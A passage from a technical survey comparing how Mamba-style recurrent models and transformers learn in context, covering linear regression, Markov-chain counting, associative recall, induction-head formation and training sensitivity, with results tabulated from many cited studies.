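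The formula is a weighted average of the products yᵢxᵢ, whose expected value is w. In a long prompt, the weights add up to about one and range from about 0.7/N for the oldest example to about 1.4/N for the newest. In the corresponding analyses of transformers, every example has a weight of about 1/N. The two estimates differ only in how they weight the same terms, although Jiang and colleagues present theirs as the result of a different mechanism, online gradient descent instead of a single batch step.

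The rule is also weaker than the delta rule, which corrects the state using the error in its prediction of yₜ from xₜ. Here the correction is proportional to c yₜxₜ − hₜ₋₁, which doesn't include that error. This hurts accuracy when there is no noise. With d = 4, least squares finds w exactly from four independent examples, while the bound on Mamba's loss after 50 examples is 0.6. Always predicting zero gives a loss of 2.

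Jiang and colleagues argue that selection is essential because S4, where B and C are constants, outputs a fixed linear combination of the inputs and cannot adapt to a new w. Their proof, however, relies on B and C depending on the token, while the selection gate is constant. The constant gate makes the network linear attention with a constant forget factor. A small simulation with d = 4 and a state dimension of 80 agreed with the theorem. The state turned toward w as the layer read more examples, and the loss stayed below the bound for prompts of 4 to 80 examples. Neither the proof nor the simulation covers several layers or the feedforward layers of a full language model.

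### Counting transitions

In a Markov chain of order k, the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last k tokens. Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2026), in *From Markov to Laplace*, trained models on binary chains with new random transition probabilities in every sequence, so that a model could learn them only from the context. The Bayesian account makes an exact prediction here. If all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate for a first-order chain is Laplace's rule,

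p(next token is j) = (nⱼ + 1)/(n + 2),

where n is the number of earlier transitions from the current token and nⱼ is the number of those that led to j. Other priors from the same family replace the 1 with a constant β and the 2 with 2β.

Bondaschi and colleagues compare two sequences that both contain three 0s and three 1s and end in 1:

| Sequence | 0→0 | 0→1 | 1→0 | 1→1 | Probability that 1 comes next |
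|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | (0 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 1/4 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 3/4 |

A recurrent layer that adds up single tokens without decay ends in the same state for two sequences that contain the same tokens in different orders. If the correct predictions differ, it must get at least one wrong. A convolution of width two solves this problem. In the construction that Bondaschi and colleagues prove correct, the convolution makes the previous token the key and the current token the value. Nothing decays, so the state becomes a table of transition counts. The current token also serves as the query and retrieves its own row of the table. The final layer then adds β to each count and divides by the total.

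This construction reproduces the optimal estimator exactly for first-order chains over any finite vocabulary. It omits Mamba's output gate and activation functions, and normalises by division instead of softmax. It is an induction-like mechanism because it binds each token to its predecessor, but it adds up all earlier occurrences, whereas an induction head would copy from one. Because its writes are purely additive, it is linear attention, the layer that computes one gradient step. On this task, the accounts of in-context learning as optimal estimation, induction and gradient descent therefore describe the same computation.

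Trained copies of the simplified model had the features of the construction. The decay factor was close to 1, keys for the wrong predecessor had almost no overlap with the query, and the added constant converged to 1. Bondaschi and colleagues also trained the full Mamba model on one half of the range of transition probabilities and tested it on the other. Its estimates were off by 0.38 at the first token but by only 0.007 after 100 tokens, which showed that it did not depend on having seen similar chains in training.

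In a variant of the task, occasional switch tokens marked a change to new transition probabilities. Mamba learned to use its selection gate to set the decay factor to zero at each switch, which erased the old counts, and to keep it at one everywhere else.

One-layer transformers failed on the Markov task with either softmax or linear attention. Two-layer transformers came close to the optimal estimator, but a one-layer Mamba came closer. This difference in depth comes from the convolution and has little to do with recurrence. A one-layer transformer with a convolution on its queries, keys and values solved the task. Mamba without its convolution needed two layers, and widening a single layer to 1,000 dimensions did not help.

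For chains of higher order k, the size of the state becomes the main constraint. The convolution must cover k + 1 tokens, and the network must track what follows each of the 2ᵏ possible contexts, because any of them may come next. Bondaschi and colleagues proved that a recurrent network of any depth needs at least 2ᵏ(1 − 3ε)log₂(1/ε) bits of state to stay within ε of the optimal estimate. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 2,400 bits. For transformers, they cite a three-layer construction whose width grows only linearly in k, and Arda and colleagues cite a later one with two layers of one head each. Both constructions can be this small because attention stores the text itself and counts only after the context is known.

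### Keeping a belief, pairing by position, finding by content

The regression results assume that each token contains an input together with its output, and that only the final prediction counts, in a prompt whose length is known from training. Arda and colleagues dropped both assumptions. In their task the outputs are noisy, and a routing rule determines which input produced each one. They score a model by its cumulative regret, which is the sum over all T steps of its expected squared error minus that of the best possible predictor. The average excess error per step shrinks toward zero if regret grows only with √T, but not if it grows in proportion to T.

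The study compared attention and recurrent networks under three routing rules. When each output arrives with its own input, the model only has to keep an estimate of the hidden vector, called a belief. When the output arrives K steps after its input, the model must also pair the two. When each step carries one of R keys and an output depends on the input that last appeared with the same key, the model must find that input by its content.

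| Where the input is | What attention needs | What a recurrent network needs |
|---|---|---|
| In the same token | One linear layer, with regret at least 15% above the minimum for fixed weightings | One layer, which reaches that minimum |
| K steps back | Two layers and a window that grows with √T | One layer, a convolution of width K + 1 and a state of fixed size |
| At the last use of the same key | Two layers with softmax and a width that grows with log R | Two layers with gates and a width that grows with R |

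Forgetting old examples helps in the plain task even though the hidden vector never changes, because the simplest layers in both families weight an example only by its age. If linear attention gives each of 10,000 examples a weight of 1/10,000, then after the first 100 it has built up only 1% of its estimate. It does better with a shorter window and larger weights. In one dimension, with a variance of 1 for the inputs, the hidden weight and the noise, the formulas of Arda and colleagues give a best window of 300 tokens for T = 10,000 and a regret of about 200. A recurrent layer with a gradual decay has a regret of about 173. Its advantage grows when some directions of the hidden vector vary more than others, because it can use a different decay rate for each. Both families can achieve lower regret with normalisation or more layers, so the 15% gap applies only to the simplest layers.

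With a delay of K steps, a single attention layer has regret proportional to T at any width and window length. So does a single recurrent layer with fixed decay if its convolution is too short to reach the input. A wider convolution fixes this, and the recurrent state can still do the averaging. Attention needs one layer to pair the inputs with the outputs and another to average over the pairs. It must also store the window it averages over, which Arda and colleagues prove must grow with √T at any fixed depth, even with softmax. The recurrent network therefore reaches the same rate with less memory when the delay is short compared with √T.

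The advantage reverses when the model must find an input by its key. Approximate matching is enough to estimate the hidden vector, because outputs paired with the wrong inputs cancel out on average. But the prediction depends on one particular input, and a mixture of several is useless. With a fixed number of layers, linear attention fails at any width, as do recurrent networks whose gates are linear functions of the token. Softmax attention can sharply select one stored token using keys of about log R dimensions. A recurrent network must instead keep the candidates distinct in its state, and with sigmoid gates in its first layer it needs a width of at least about R/log R.

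This failure of linear attention is compatible with the recall circuit of Koren and colleagues, which applies linear attention after a short convolution and can recall many facts, because the two results use different keys. Koren and colleagues let the model learn an embedding for each token, with as many dimensions as recall requires. Arda and colleagues supply keys with only about log R dimensions, and a linear projection cannot make R of them nearly orthogonal, however wide the layer is.

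### Full models on the same tasks

Arda and colleagues repeated the comparisons with Mamba-2 and with LLaMA-type transformers, which have softmax and feedforward layers. They tested how well the models maintain a belief using two tasks of 128 noisy observations. When the hidden value was constant, so that the best predictor weighted all observations equally, Mamba-2 had 1.9 times the transformer's regret. When the value drifted and recent observations deserved more weight, the transformer had 4.3 times Mamba-2's regret. These gaps reflect what each model learns easily, since starting weights that favoured the other kind of averaging removed 60% of Mamba-2's error on the constant task and 70% of the transformer's on the drifting one. With four times as many training steps, the transformer learned to favour recent observations from ordinary starting weights. The experiments support the claim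 that recurrent layers favour recent evidence, but they don't show that either full model is incapable of the other weighting.

The evidence about delays is stronger. The models had to predict whether a chosen option would pay a reward, with 30 options and feedback that arrived 16 steps late. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the history and 1 means optimal prediction, one-layer transformers scored below 0.01. Mamba-2 stayed near zero with a convolution of width 16 and improved at width 17, the smallest width that spans the delay. Adding a second Mamba-2 layer did not lower this threshold. Counting both parameters and memory of the context, the smallest transformer to score at least 0.8 stored 25,697 numbers, about 5.2 times the 4,909 stored by the smallest such Mamba-2. On a related task the ratio was 2.2, so the direction of Mamba-2's advantage is more reliable than its size. The advantage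 also depends on fitting the convolution to the task, since the width-four convolution common in these architectures reaches back only three tokens.

For retrieval by key, the difference was much larger. These are the smallest widths at which each two-layer model reached a score of 0.8:

| Number of keys R | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
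| Mamba-2 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | not reached at 16,384 |

The width Mamba-2 needed quadrupled each time the number of keys doubled, which is faster than the theory requires. Training probably accounts for part of this, because at 128 keys the best score fell from 0.28 to 0.19 when the width doubled to 16,384, even though a wider model can always reproduce the outputs of a narrower one. On a simpler version of the task, Mamba-2 succeeded with 128 keys, but the width it needed again quadrupled with each doubling from 16 keys upward.

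Arda and colleagues also removed individual components. Without softmax, the transformer never reached 0.8. Mamba-2 succeeded just as often when its decay no longer depended on the input, and failed only when they also removed the nonlinear functions applied to what it writes. The experiments support the theorem's general claim that content retrieval needs sharp nonlinear selection. This selection comes from the gates in the proof, but it need not in Mamba-2.

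All the results on delays and keys come from the best of several training runs, and Arda and colleagues gave the models extra help in both tasks. For the delay task, they set the initial weights to favour a lag of 16. For the key task, they first trained the early layers to pair each reward with its source. The successes show what the architectures can represent, but give little evidence about what ordinary language-model training would produce.

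Bondaschi and colleagues tested their conclusion that the convolution is important on ordinary text, measuring perplexity (the exponential of the average prediction loss) on Wikipedia articles. In a Mamba-2 model with 14.5 million parameters, removing the convolution raised perplexity from 27.55 to 30.68, and removing the input-dependent decay raised it to 32.16. In a 12-layer model with 110 million parameters, the same changes raised it only from 21.38 to 21.46 and 21.71, respectively. They suggest that other layers take over the convolution's role in deeper models, which would agree with their finding that two Mamba layers without a convolution can learn the Markov task.

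## Small networks trained from scratch on in-context learning tasks

Two early experiments that trained recurrent networks and transformers side by side reached opposite conclusions about in-context learning. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) found that the recurrent networks never learned in context. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) found that they learned in context better than transformers. Both tested the LSTM (long short-term memory), the most widely used recurrent network before transformers, so the disagreement came from the tasks and the training.

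### Two tasks with opposite results

Chan and colleagues trained networks to label pictures of handwritten characters. Each training sequence showed eight pictures, each followed by a number as its label, and then a ninth picture to label. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise it. In "bursty" sequences, which made up 90% of the training data in this comparison, the ninth character had also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could copy the label instead. The test used two characters absent from training, with four examples of each and labels assigned at random, so the network could only succeed by copying. Transformers learned to copy the labels, but LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks of the same size never did better than chance. They were also worse than the transformer at memorising labels, so a preference for memorising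 does not explain their failure.

Xie and colleagues generated each training document from one of five hidden Markov models, random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. Each test prompt contained up to 64 short examples from one of the five models and a further example for the network to complete. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, an LSTM with 28 million parameters got 96% right, while a transformer with 115 million got 85%. With a vocabulary of 150, both were almost perfect. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with a vocabulary of 100 and again found the LSTM ahead, at 96%, with Mamba at 87% and a transformer at 84%. The difference between Mamba and the transformer is within the margin of error.

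The text task only requires a network to recognise which of five familiar sources it is reading, and a small recurrent state can store that information. When Xie and colleagues tested a transformer on new sources, in-context learning failed. The picture task requires a network to bind a new picture to an arbitrary label and retrieve that label later. Arda and colleagues later proved that attention has a large advantage in this kind of retrieval. The training incentives also differed. A network could solve the picture task during training by memorising labels, but it had to infer the source of the artificial text to predict it well.

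The text experiment also complicates the Bayesian account. The LSTM and the largest transformer had similar losses on new training-style documents (1.35 and 1.33), but their accuracy on prompts differed by 11 percentage points. A prompt joins independent examples, so it is unlikely under the training distribution. Two networks can therefore approximate the same optimal predictor on ordinary documents and still behave differently on prompts.

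### Thirteen architectures

Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) compared thirteen architectures in *Is Attention Required for ICL?* to find out how general the two results were. These included three older recurrent networks (a plain RNN, the LSTM and the similar GRU), two convolutional networks, and two transformers based on GPT-2 and Llama 2. The other six were newer alternatives to attention: S4, H3, Hyena, Mamba, RetNet (linear attention with a fixed decay) and RWKV.

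The networks had at most about 500,000 parameters. The tasks were associative recall, linear regression, and classifying points into labelled clusters. Each prompt contained a new problem with up to 32 examples. All thirteen architectures learned in context on the easiest version of each task. For recall with 20 symbols, the best run of every architecture was at least 96% accurate after 31 examples.

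The architectures performed differently on harder versions of the task. With 40 symbols, the transformers, Mamba, RetNet, RWKV, H3 and Hyena all reached about 80% accuracy. The maximum is not much higher, because the task draws keys at random and some queried keys have not appeared before. The best LSTM reached 74%, the best GRU 71% and the best plain recurrent network 40%.

These figures come from the best of many runs with different learning rates, depths and random seeds. The average LSTM run reached only 16% and the average GRU run 24%, while Mamba's average was the same as its best. Lee and colleagues attribute the older networks' good results to "a few lucky combinations of hyperparameters". One successful run proves that an architecture can do the task, but a researcher who trained only a few LSTMs would probably have concluded that they can't.

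### Longer prompts than in training

Lee and colleagues also tested the trained networks on prompts with up to 1,024 examples. These are the accuracies of the best runs on recall with 30 symbols, for queries at different positions in the prompt:

| Architecture | 32nd (longest in training) | 64th | 128th | 1,024th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 91% | 100% | 88% | 19% |
| RWKV | 92% | 100% | 87% | 40% |
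| RetNet | 92% | 83% | 63% | 62% |
| GRU | 90% | 98% | 97% | 79% |
| GPT-2 design | 91% | 90% | 88% | 78% |
| Llama 2 design | 91% | 89% | 52% | 3% |

These declines occurred because the networks had learned procedures that broke down at unfamiliar lengths. The limited capacity of a fixed-size memory does not explain them. With only 30 symbols, a long prompt soon contains every pair, and further examples only repeat them. The Llama design also declined the most, even though it keeps every token available. For transformers, part of the problem was how they encode positions. Without position encodings, the best run kept nearly perfect recall at all lengths.

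Linear regression with 20-dimensional inputs showed a similar pattern. After 31 examples, Mamba's average squared error was 0.03, as low as ridge regression's. After 127 examples it was 26.7, worse than the error of about 20 from always predicting zero. The GRU's error was much higher than Mamba's after 31 examples, at 4.9, but fell to 1.6 after 127.

Mamba's developers had found far better generalisation in their own induction test. Mamba, trained on sequences of 256 tokens, remained perfectly accurate at over a million tokens. The best transformer's accuracy fell to 68% at 1,024 tokens and 8% at 16,384, the longest sequence that fitted in memory. The accuracy of H3, whose state updates do not depend on the input, fell to 40% at 1,024 tokens.

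The difference probably comes from how much the network has to remember. Park and colleagues point out that the induction test has a single retrieval key. Mamba can write one association to its state and use the selection gate to ignore everything else, so the state need not change as the sequence gets longer. In the recall task of Lee and colleagues, every new pair may matter, and a network that keeps writing to its state can drift into states it never encountered in training. The million-token result therefore shows that Mamba can retain one association across many irrelevant tokens, which is a narrower ability than recall over long contexts.

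### Memorising or using the context

Lee and colleagues then returned to the picture task with all thirteen architectures and varied the share of bursty sequences. When no sequences were bursty, none learned in context. At 50%, the Llama design and Hyena usually did. At 90%, the GPT-2 design, Mamba, H3 and RWKV usually also did. The older recurrent networks, the convolutional networks, S4 and RetNet usually memorised the labels even when every sequence was bursty.

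All three older recurrent networks learned this task in context in at least one run. This contradicts the finding of Chan and colleagues that recurrent networks cannot do so, although their finding does hold for typical runs. Only one of the convolutional networks failed in every run.

RetNet was among the best architectures on recall and regression, where a network could succeed only by using the context, but it learned to use the context in just 2 of 108 runs on the picture task. A network can therefore be capable of in-context learning and still rarely acquire it when memorising also works. Chan and colleagues saw some transformers switch from using the context to memorising later in training. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) found in a modified version of the task that in-context learning of rare characters appeared first and then faded when the training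 set was large.

### Inferring functions

Unlike recall tasks, where the answer is already in the prompt, some experiments require the network to work out a rule and apply it to a new input. In *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (2024), Grazzi, Siems and colleagues trained networks of about 9.5 million parameters on four kinds of hidden function: linear functions, linear functions that depend on only a few inputs, small neural networks, and decision trees. Mamba and a transformer both came close to least squares on linear functions for prompts of up to 40 examples, the training length. On longer prompts, all three Mamba runs became much less accurate, while two of the three transformer runs hardly changed. The transformers had no position encodings, so this result is consistent with evidence that such encodings hurt generalisation to longer prompts. On the small neural networks and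 decision trees, both architectures kept improving beyond the training length.

S4 did much worse than Mamba on linear functions, and Grazzi and colleagues suspected that its constant state updates were the cause. Park and colleagues tested this more directly by placing S4's constant update inside Mamba's surrounding layers. On linear regression, this hybrid performed much closer to Mamba than to plain S4, so the gates and the arrangement of layers mattered more than selection, which makes state updates depend on the input. Selection helped more when the functions to be learned were neural networks or decision trees. Jiang and colleagues' argument that selection is essential for linear regression applies to a single layer. In a deeper network, multiplicative gates between layers can also make the computation depend on the input.

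Grazzi and colleagues also looked inside the networks for evidence for the gradient-descent account. They passed each layer's output through the network's final decoder, allowing only a rescaling and a shift, and measured the error of the resulting prediction. On both kinds of linear function, the error fell steadily from layer to layer in Mamba and in the transformer, as it would if each layer improved on the previous layer's solution. But both networks did better than 24 steps of gradient descent, and better than an improved variant of it, so they were not simply running that algorithm. On prompts with 160 examples, Mamba's middle layers reached a good solution and its later layers made it worse.

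### Where Mamba beats transformers and where it fails

Park and colleagues also confirmed that Mamba roughly matches transformers at learning linear functions and small neural networks in context, and added tasks on which the two perform differently.

Mamba's clearest advantage was on sparse parity. Each input is a list of ten numbers, all +1 or −1, and the output is the product of two of them. For example, if the positions are 2 and 7, the output is +1 when those two numbers have the same sign. The positions change from prompt to prompt, so the network must infer them from the examples. A two-layer Mamba solved the task, while transformers with up to 24 layers did no better than guessing after a million training steps. There are only 45 possible pairs, and a few examples rule out most of them, so limited memory or a lack of evidence can't explain the transformers' failure.

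Mamba also solved parity with S4's constant update, so selection does not explain its success. Park and colleagues suggest that the short convolution or the gates may explain it. Transformers had difficulty with parity, but a transformer with a single Mamba block at the start learned it almost as efficiently as a pure Mamba.

On noisy regression, Mamba did better than the transformer when 90% of the examples were identical dummies, particularly when tested on clean prompts afterwards. The transformer did better when half of the examples were misleading and varied from one to the next, and it also did better on decision trees.

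Mamba failed on a version of MQAR in which keys and values are random vectors instead of tokens. With 32 pairs, its mean squared error was above 0.1 in every setting, while a transformer's fell below 0.000001 in the best case. A four-layer Mamba with one attention layer in the middle had an error of about 0.00006, compared with 0.15 for a Mamba of the same size without attention.

Mamba recalls tokens much better than vectors that are new in every prompt, because it can learn embeddings that keep a fixed set of keys apart. The survey *Visual Mamba* (2024) reports that Mamba-2 improves on Mamba in some of the tasks where Mamba struggled, but Arda and colleagues found that Mamba-2 still needs far more width than a transformer to retrieve by key.

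### Learning a random language

Recall and function learning tasks have one correct answer per query. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a task closer to text, in which several continuations can be correct. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one randomly generated finite automaton, a machine that emits a symbol each time it moves from one state to another. The network had to predict symbols that this automaton allows. The automata had 4 to 12 states, and those used for testing did not appear in training.

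Of the ten architectures tested, transformers clearly did best. Most of the others did worse than a simple program that counts which symbols followed the last few symbols earlier in the prompt, unless they were trained on a great deal of data. By contrast, every architecture except S4 succeeded on an ordinary associative recall test with 40 symbols after training on 5,000 examples.

Park and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with longer training. The accuracy is the share of predictions that the automaton allows:

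| Architecture | 15 passes through the data | 120 passes |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 51.0% | 73.5% |
| Mamba | 69.4% | 87.8% |
| Transformer | 92.6% | 98.9% |
| Hybrid of Mamba and attention | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Much of Mamba's initial deficit therefore reflected slow learning, though a gap remained. The hybrid learned faster than either of its components.

Akyürek and colleagues traced the transformers' success to what they call n-gram heads, which extend induction heads to longer matches. In an eight-layer transformer, heads in the second and third layers each attended to the previous token, together giving each position information about the two tokens before it. A head in the fifth layer then attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the latest two tokens, so after A B C … A B, it attended to C. The transformer's predictions were closer to those of a program that counts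 such continuations than to the automaton's true probabilities, which suggests that it used local statistics instead of reconstructing the automaton.

Recurrent networks can also count how often each symbol follows a given context, but the state they need grows rapidly with the length of that context. Bondaschi and colleagues later proved this for binary chains. An alphabet of 18 symbols has 18 possible contexts of one symbol and 324 of two.

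To test whether the other architectures did worse because they lacked such matching, Akyürek and colleagues built fixed n-gram heads into two of them. Heads that match one preceding token raised the accuracy of Gated Linear Attention from 53% to 82%, and adding heads that match two tokens raised it to 93%, the same as a transformer's. RetNet rose only from 80% to 81% with the one-token heads, but it also reached 93% with both. The heads can look up continuations in a compact index, but in ordinary text that index grows as new phrases appear, so the model no longer has a fixed-size memory.

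The heads also helped on real text. In language models with 340 million parameters, they lowered perplexity from 16.55 to 15.86 for RetNet, from 15.65 to 15.24 for Gated Linear Attention and from 16.96 to 15.82 for a transformer. The transformer improved most, although it can learn such heads by itself. Without the added heads, it had the highest perplexity of the three, so the ranking on random languages did not hold for real text at this scale.

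### From designed tasks to text

In most of these experiments, a network can lower its training loss only by using the context. Networks without softmax attention succeed, so in-context learning does not require it. However, they might not learn the same skill from ordinary text, because memorising facts also lowers the loss there and text seldom consists of solved examples.

Results on the picture task suggest that training on natural text may encourage in-context learning. Chan and colleagues found that transformers needed bursty data and many rare characters to learn in context, and words in natural text are both bursty and mostly rare. When character frequencies followed roughly the same power law as word frequencies, a transformer memorised the common characters and still learned new ones from context. Lee and colleagues varied only burstiness for the other architectures, so their experiments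 do not show whether word-like frequencies would have the same effect on recurrent networks.

However, they did train all thirteen architectures on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models had about 33 million parameters. In most of them, including many without attention heads, the benefit of later context rose abruptly during training. Transformers and Mamba benefited most.

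A few-shot test on the same models was less encouraging. Prompts contained lines such as "Lilly played with her friends. Lilly is happy", and the model had to complete a new line with "happy" or "sad". Accuracy rose with the first few examples, then levelled off. Lee and colleagues suspect that the examples merely made the models more likely to answer with one of the two words. When they swapped the labels, so that happy events led to "sad", most architectures failed to follow the examples. Hyena was an exception, improving until it had seen five examples of each kind. With the normal labels, however, its accuracy fell as examples were added, and Lee and colleagues could not reconcile the two results.

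## How recall develops during training

In small experiments, the best LSTM often solved a task that the average LSTM failed. Whether a network learns to recall therefore depends on both its architecture and how training unfolds. Researchers understand this process best in transformers, where recall usually appears suddenly.

### The sudden drop in transformers

Induction heads form during a short period that appears as a bump in the loss curve. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture in a way that shifted when the bump occurred, the improvement in in-context learning shifted with it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes the same pattern in a small transformer trained to label items from examples in its context. The loss fell abruptly to almost zero as heads in the second layer began to attend to the correct label. Cutting the direct path from the first-layer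 heads to the output then lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so the first layer mattered only through its input to the second.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, explain why recall appears suddenly, using a simplified attention layer whose correct output depends on one token out of T. Attention is uniform at first, so that token receives only 1/T of it. The weights that process the token therefore get a weak training signal, and attention gets none until those weights have begun to learn. After that, the weights and attention improve each other, and the loss drops quickly. The length of the plateau before the drop is roughly proportional to T, and repeating the relevant token within the context shortens the plateau.

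### When induction heads form

Muşat and colleagues analysed the complete induction head. Their task lists N items, each followed by its label, and then repeats one item as the query. In a simplified two-layer transformer, they found that only three parameters account for the circuit and proved that they develop in a fixed order.

1. The output weight comes first. Untrained attention layers return an average over the context, of which the correct label makes up a share of about 1/N. The model learns to output this average in a time proportional to N.
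2. The second layer then learns to match the query with items. It depends on the first layer, which so far gives each label only a faint trace of the item before it. The two weak signals multiply, so this step takes a time proportional to N².
3. Finally, the first layer learns to attend to the previous token. The other two parts are now in place and the training signal is strong, so this happens quickly.

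The parts thus form in the reverse of the order the finished circuit uses them in. Doubling the number of pairs makes the whole process take about four times as long. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, all inputs are orthogonal and the query always refers to the last pair. It also holds every other parameter at zero, but this seems harmless because the head formed almost identically in experiments where those parameters could change.

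In ordinary text, longer contexts have the opposite effect on the number of updates. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size B (the number of sequences per update) and the context size C. They found that induction heads appear after about

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

updates. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, that is about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the context to 2,048 tokens cuts the number of updates by 35% but raises the number of tokens by 30%. The formula fits models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size does not improve the prediction.

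Aoyama and colleagues attribute the difference from recall experiments to three effects of longer contexts. Two of them help, since each training update covers more tokens and natural text contains more repeated word pairs. The third makes retrieval harder, because there are more distractors and the relevant token may be farther away. A recall task isolates this third effect, but the first two seem to outweigh it in ordinary text.

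The same study found that two statistics determine whether induction heads form. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A that was followed by a different token B. *Reliability* is the probability that B follows again. In 60 models trained on artificial text with natural word-pair statistics, heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not when the two values were swapped. Both settings contain the same number of repeated pairs, so reliability matters more than frequency. According to the fitted boundary, heads need a reliability of about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1, and about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01.

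Repetition alone was not enough. When each token in the underlying language was independent of the previous one, no head passed the standard attention test even at the highest repetition rates, although other measures showed partial copying. Word-like frequencies and word categories mattered only near the boundary. These results complement the finding that bursty data encourages in-context learning, but they all come from transformers.

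### Sudden and gradual learning

Softmax may be one cause of the suddenness. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied only the previous-token step, training one attention layer to output the token before each position. With softmax attention, the loss dropped abruptly once the training set reached about 300 sequences. With linear attention, the loss first fell smoothly as the layer learned to average over the whole context. It then levelled off and declined gradually as the copying pattern sharpened. Their theory predicts that the best softmax solution jumps from one attention pattern to another, while the best linear solution changes continuously.

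This is only indirect evidence about recurrent models. The linear layer could see later tokens, so it was not a recurrence, and the transition depended on the amount of data rather than the number of training steps. A recurrent layer with a short convolution can also access the previous token from the start of training, so it has less to learn.

Okpekpe and Orvieto compared the training curves of one-layer models on MQAR with 16 pairs in 256 tokens. Hyena, a gated-convolution model, improved smoothly until it solved the task. The transformer's loss had a sudden bump, but its accuracy hardly changed and it did not learn recall. They suggest that part of an induction head forms at the bump, but that a single layer cannot use it. In the main text they report a significant loss bump for Mamba, like the transformer's, but in describing the plotted curves they call Mamba's learning smooth, so only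 Hyena offers a clear contrast. Given the Hyena and transformer results, the shape of a loss curve is weak evidence for what a network has learned.

### Learning rate, width and depth

The curves came from a larger study of over 3,000 training runs on MQAR and copying. Its main subject was the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Two-layer transformers solved MQAR over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena had near-perfect accuracy within a narrow range, but accuracy near zero at most learning rates.

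A coarse search therefore puts recurrent models at a disadvantage. If an experimenter tries a few widely spaced values, almost any of them will work for a transformer, but the range that works for Mamba may fall between two of them. Okpekpe and Orvieto showed that this happened with the values used in *Zoology*, which had argued that recurrent models need a width close to the sequence length to solve MQAR. With a finer search, Mamba solved long sequences at much smaller widths. Hyena also improved but still trailed the transformer at small widths, so poor tuning explains only part of its deficit.

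Comparisons at equal parameter counts can mislead in a similar way, because the two kinds of model benefit from different uses of extra parameters. On MQAR, one-layer transformers failed at every width up to 2,048, while two-layer transformers succeeded at the smallest width tested, 64. Recurrent models improved mainly with width, which also enlarges their state. The results on copying show how much this choice matters:

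| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Copying accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that the architectures differ mainly in how well they train, not in what they can express. That is plausible for these tasks, since the hardest MQAR setting has 64 pairs from a vocabulary of 8,192, so the values take 64 × 13 = 832 bits, far less than even a small Mamba can store. But the counting argument rules out their conclusion for sufficiently long contexts.

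Later experiments partly support the claim about tuning. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) compared the official Mamba-2 layer with a modified Gated DeltaNet, using five runs at each learning rate:

| Learning rate | Mamba-2 recall | Modified Gated DeltaNet recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.867 | 0.967 |
| 0.003 | 0.955 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.606 | 0.330 |

Tuning removed most of Mamba-2's errors and about half of its deficit. However, *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that pure state-space models were remarkably insensitive to the learning rate on a related recall task, while some hybrids made mostly of state-space layers worked well only in a narrow range of learning rates. The ranking of architectures also stayed mostly the same between learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.001. The width of the workable range thus seems to depend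 on the task and the implementation, so a careful comparison has to measure it each time.

The cause of the instability is uncertain. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that DeltaNet was as robust as a transformer at widths up to 256, while Mamba-2 was only slightly more stable than Mamba. They suspect the cause is the decay in Mamba's state update, which shrinks the influence of early tokens and, with it, the training signal that would teach the model to use them. DeltaNet lacks this decay, but Gated DeltaNet has it, which might be why four of Gated DeltaNet's five runs collapsed at the highest learning rate in the other study.

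### Decay and the pull of memorisation

Decay can also lead a model to memorise instead of using its context. Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) analysed this in *On the Importance of Gating*, using a task with P items, each with a usual label of +1 or −1. In every training example, the model sees some items with their labels and then has to predict the label of one of them. Each label in the context is flipped with probability ε, and the flipped label counts as correct. With ε = 0.1, a model can get 90% right by memorising the usual labels, but it has to use the context to get them all right.

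Their model is linear attention with a constant forget factor. Each token contains an item and its label, so the model does not need to bind neighbouring tokens. Training changes only the decay rate and the output weights. Some output weights respond to the item itself and can memorise its usual label, while one responds to the label retrieved from the state. Let α be the fraction of a stored pair that survives until the query arrives. At the start of training, retrieval's contribution to the correct answer grows faster than memorisation's by a factor of

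Pα² / ((1 − 2ε)(1 + α)²).

The factor P appears because every example trains the single retrieval weight, whereas the model must memorise each item separately. α is squared because decay weakens both the training signal for that weight and the weight's effect on the output. The model therefore learns retrieval faster than memorisation at first if α is above roughly √((1 − 2ε)/P), which is about 0.09 for 100 items and ε = 0.1. If the state keeps 90% of its content at each step, α falls below this threshold for any pair more than about 23 steps before the query, and memorisation is initially faster.

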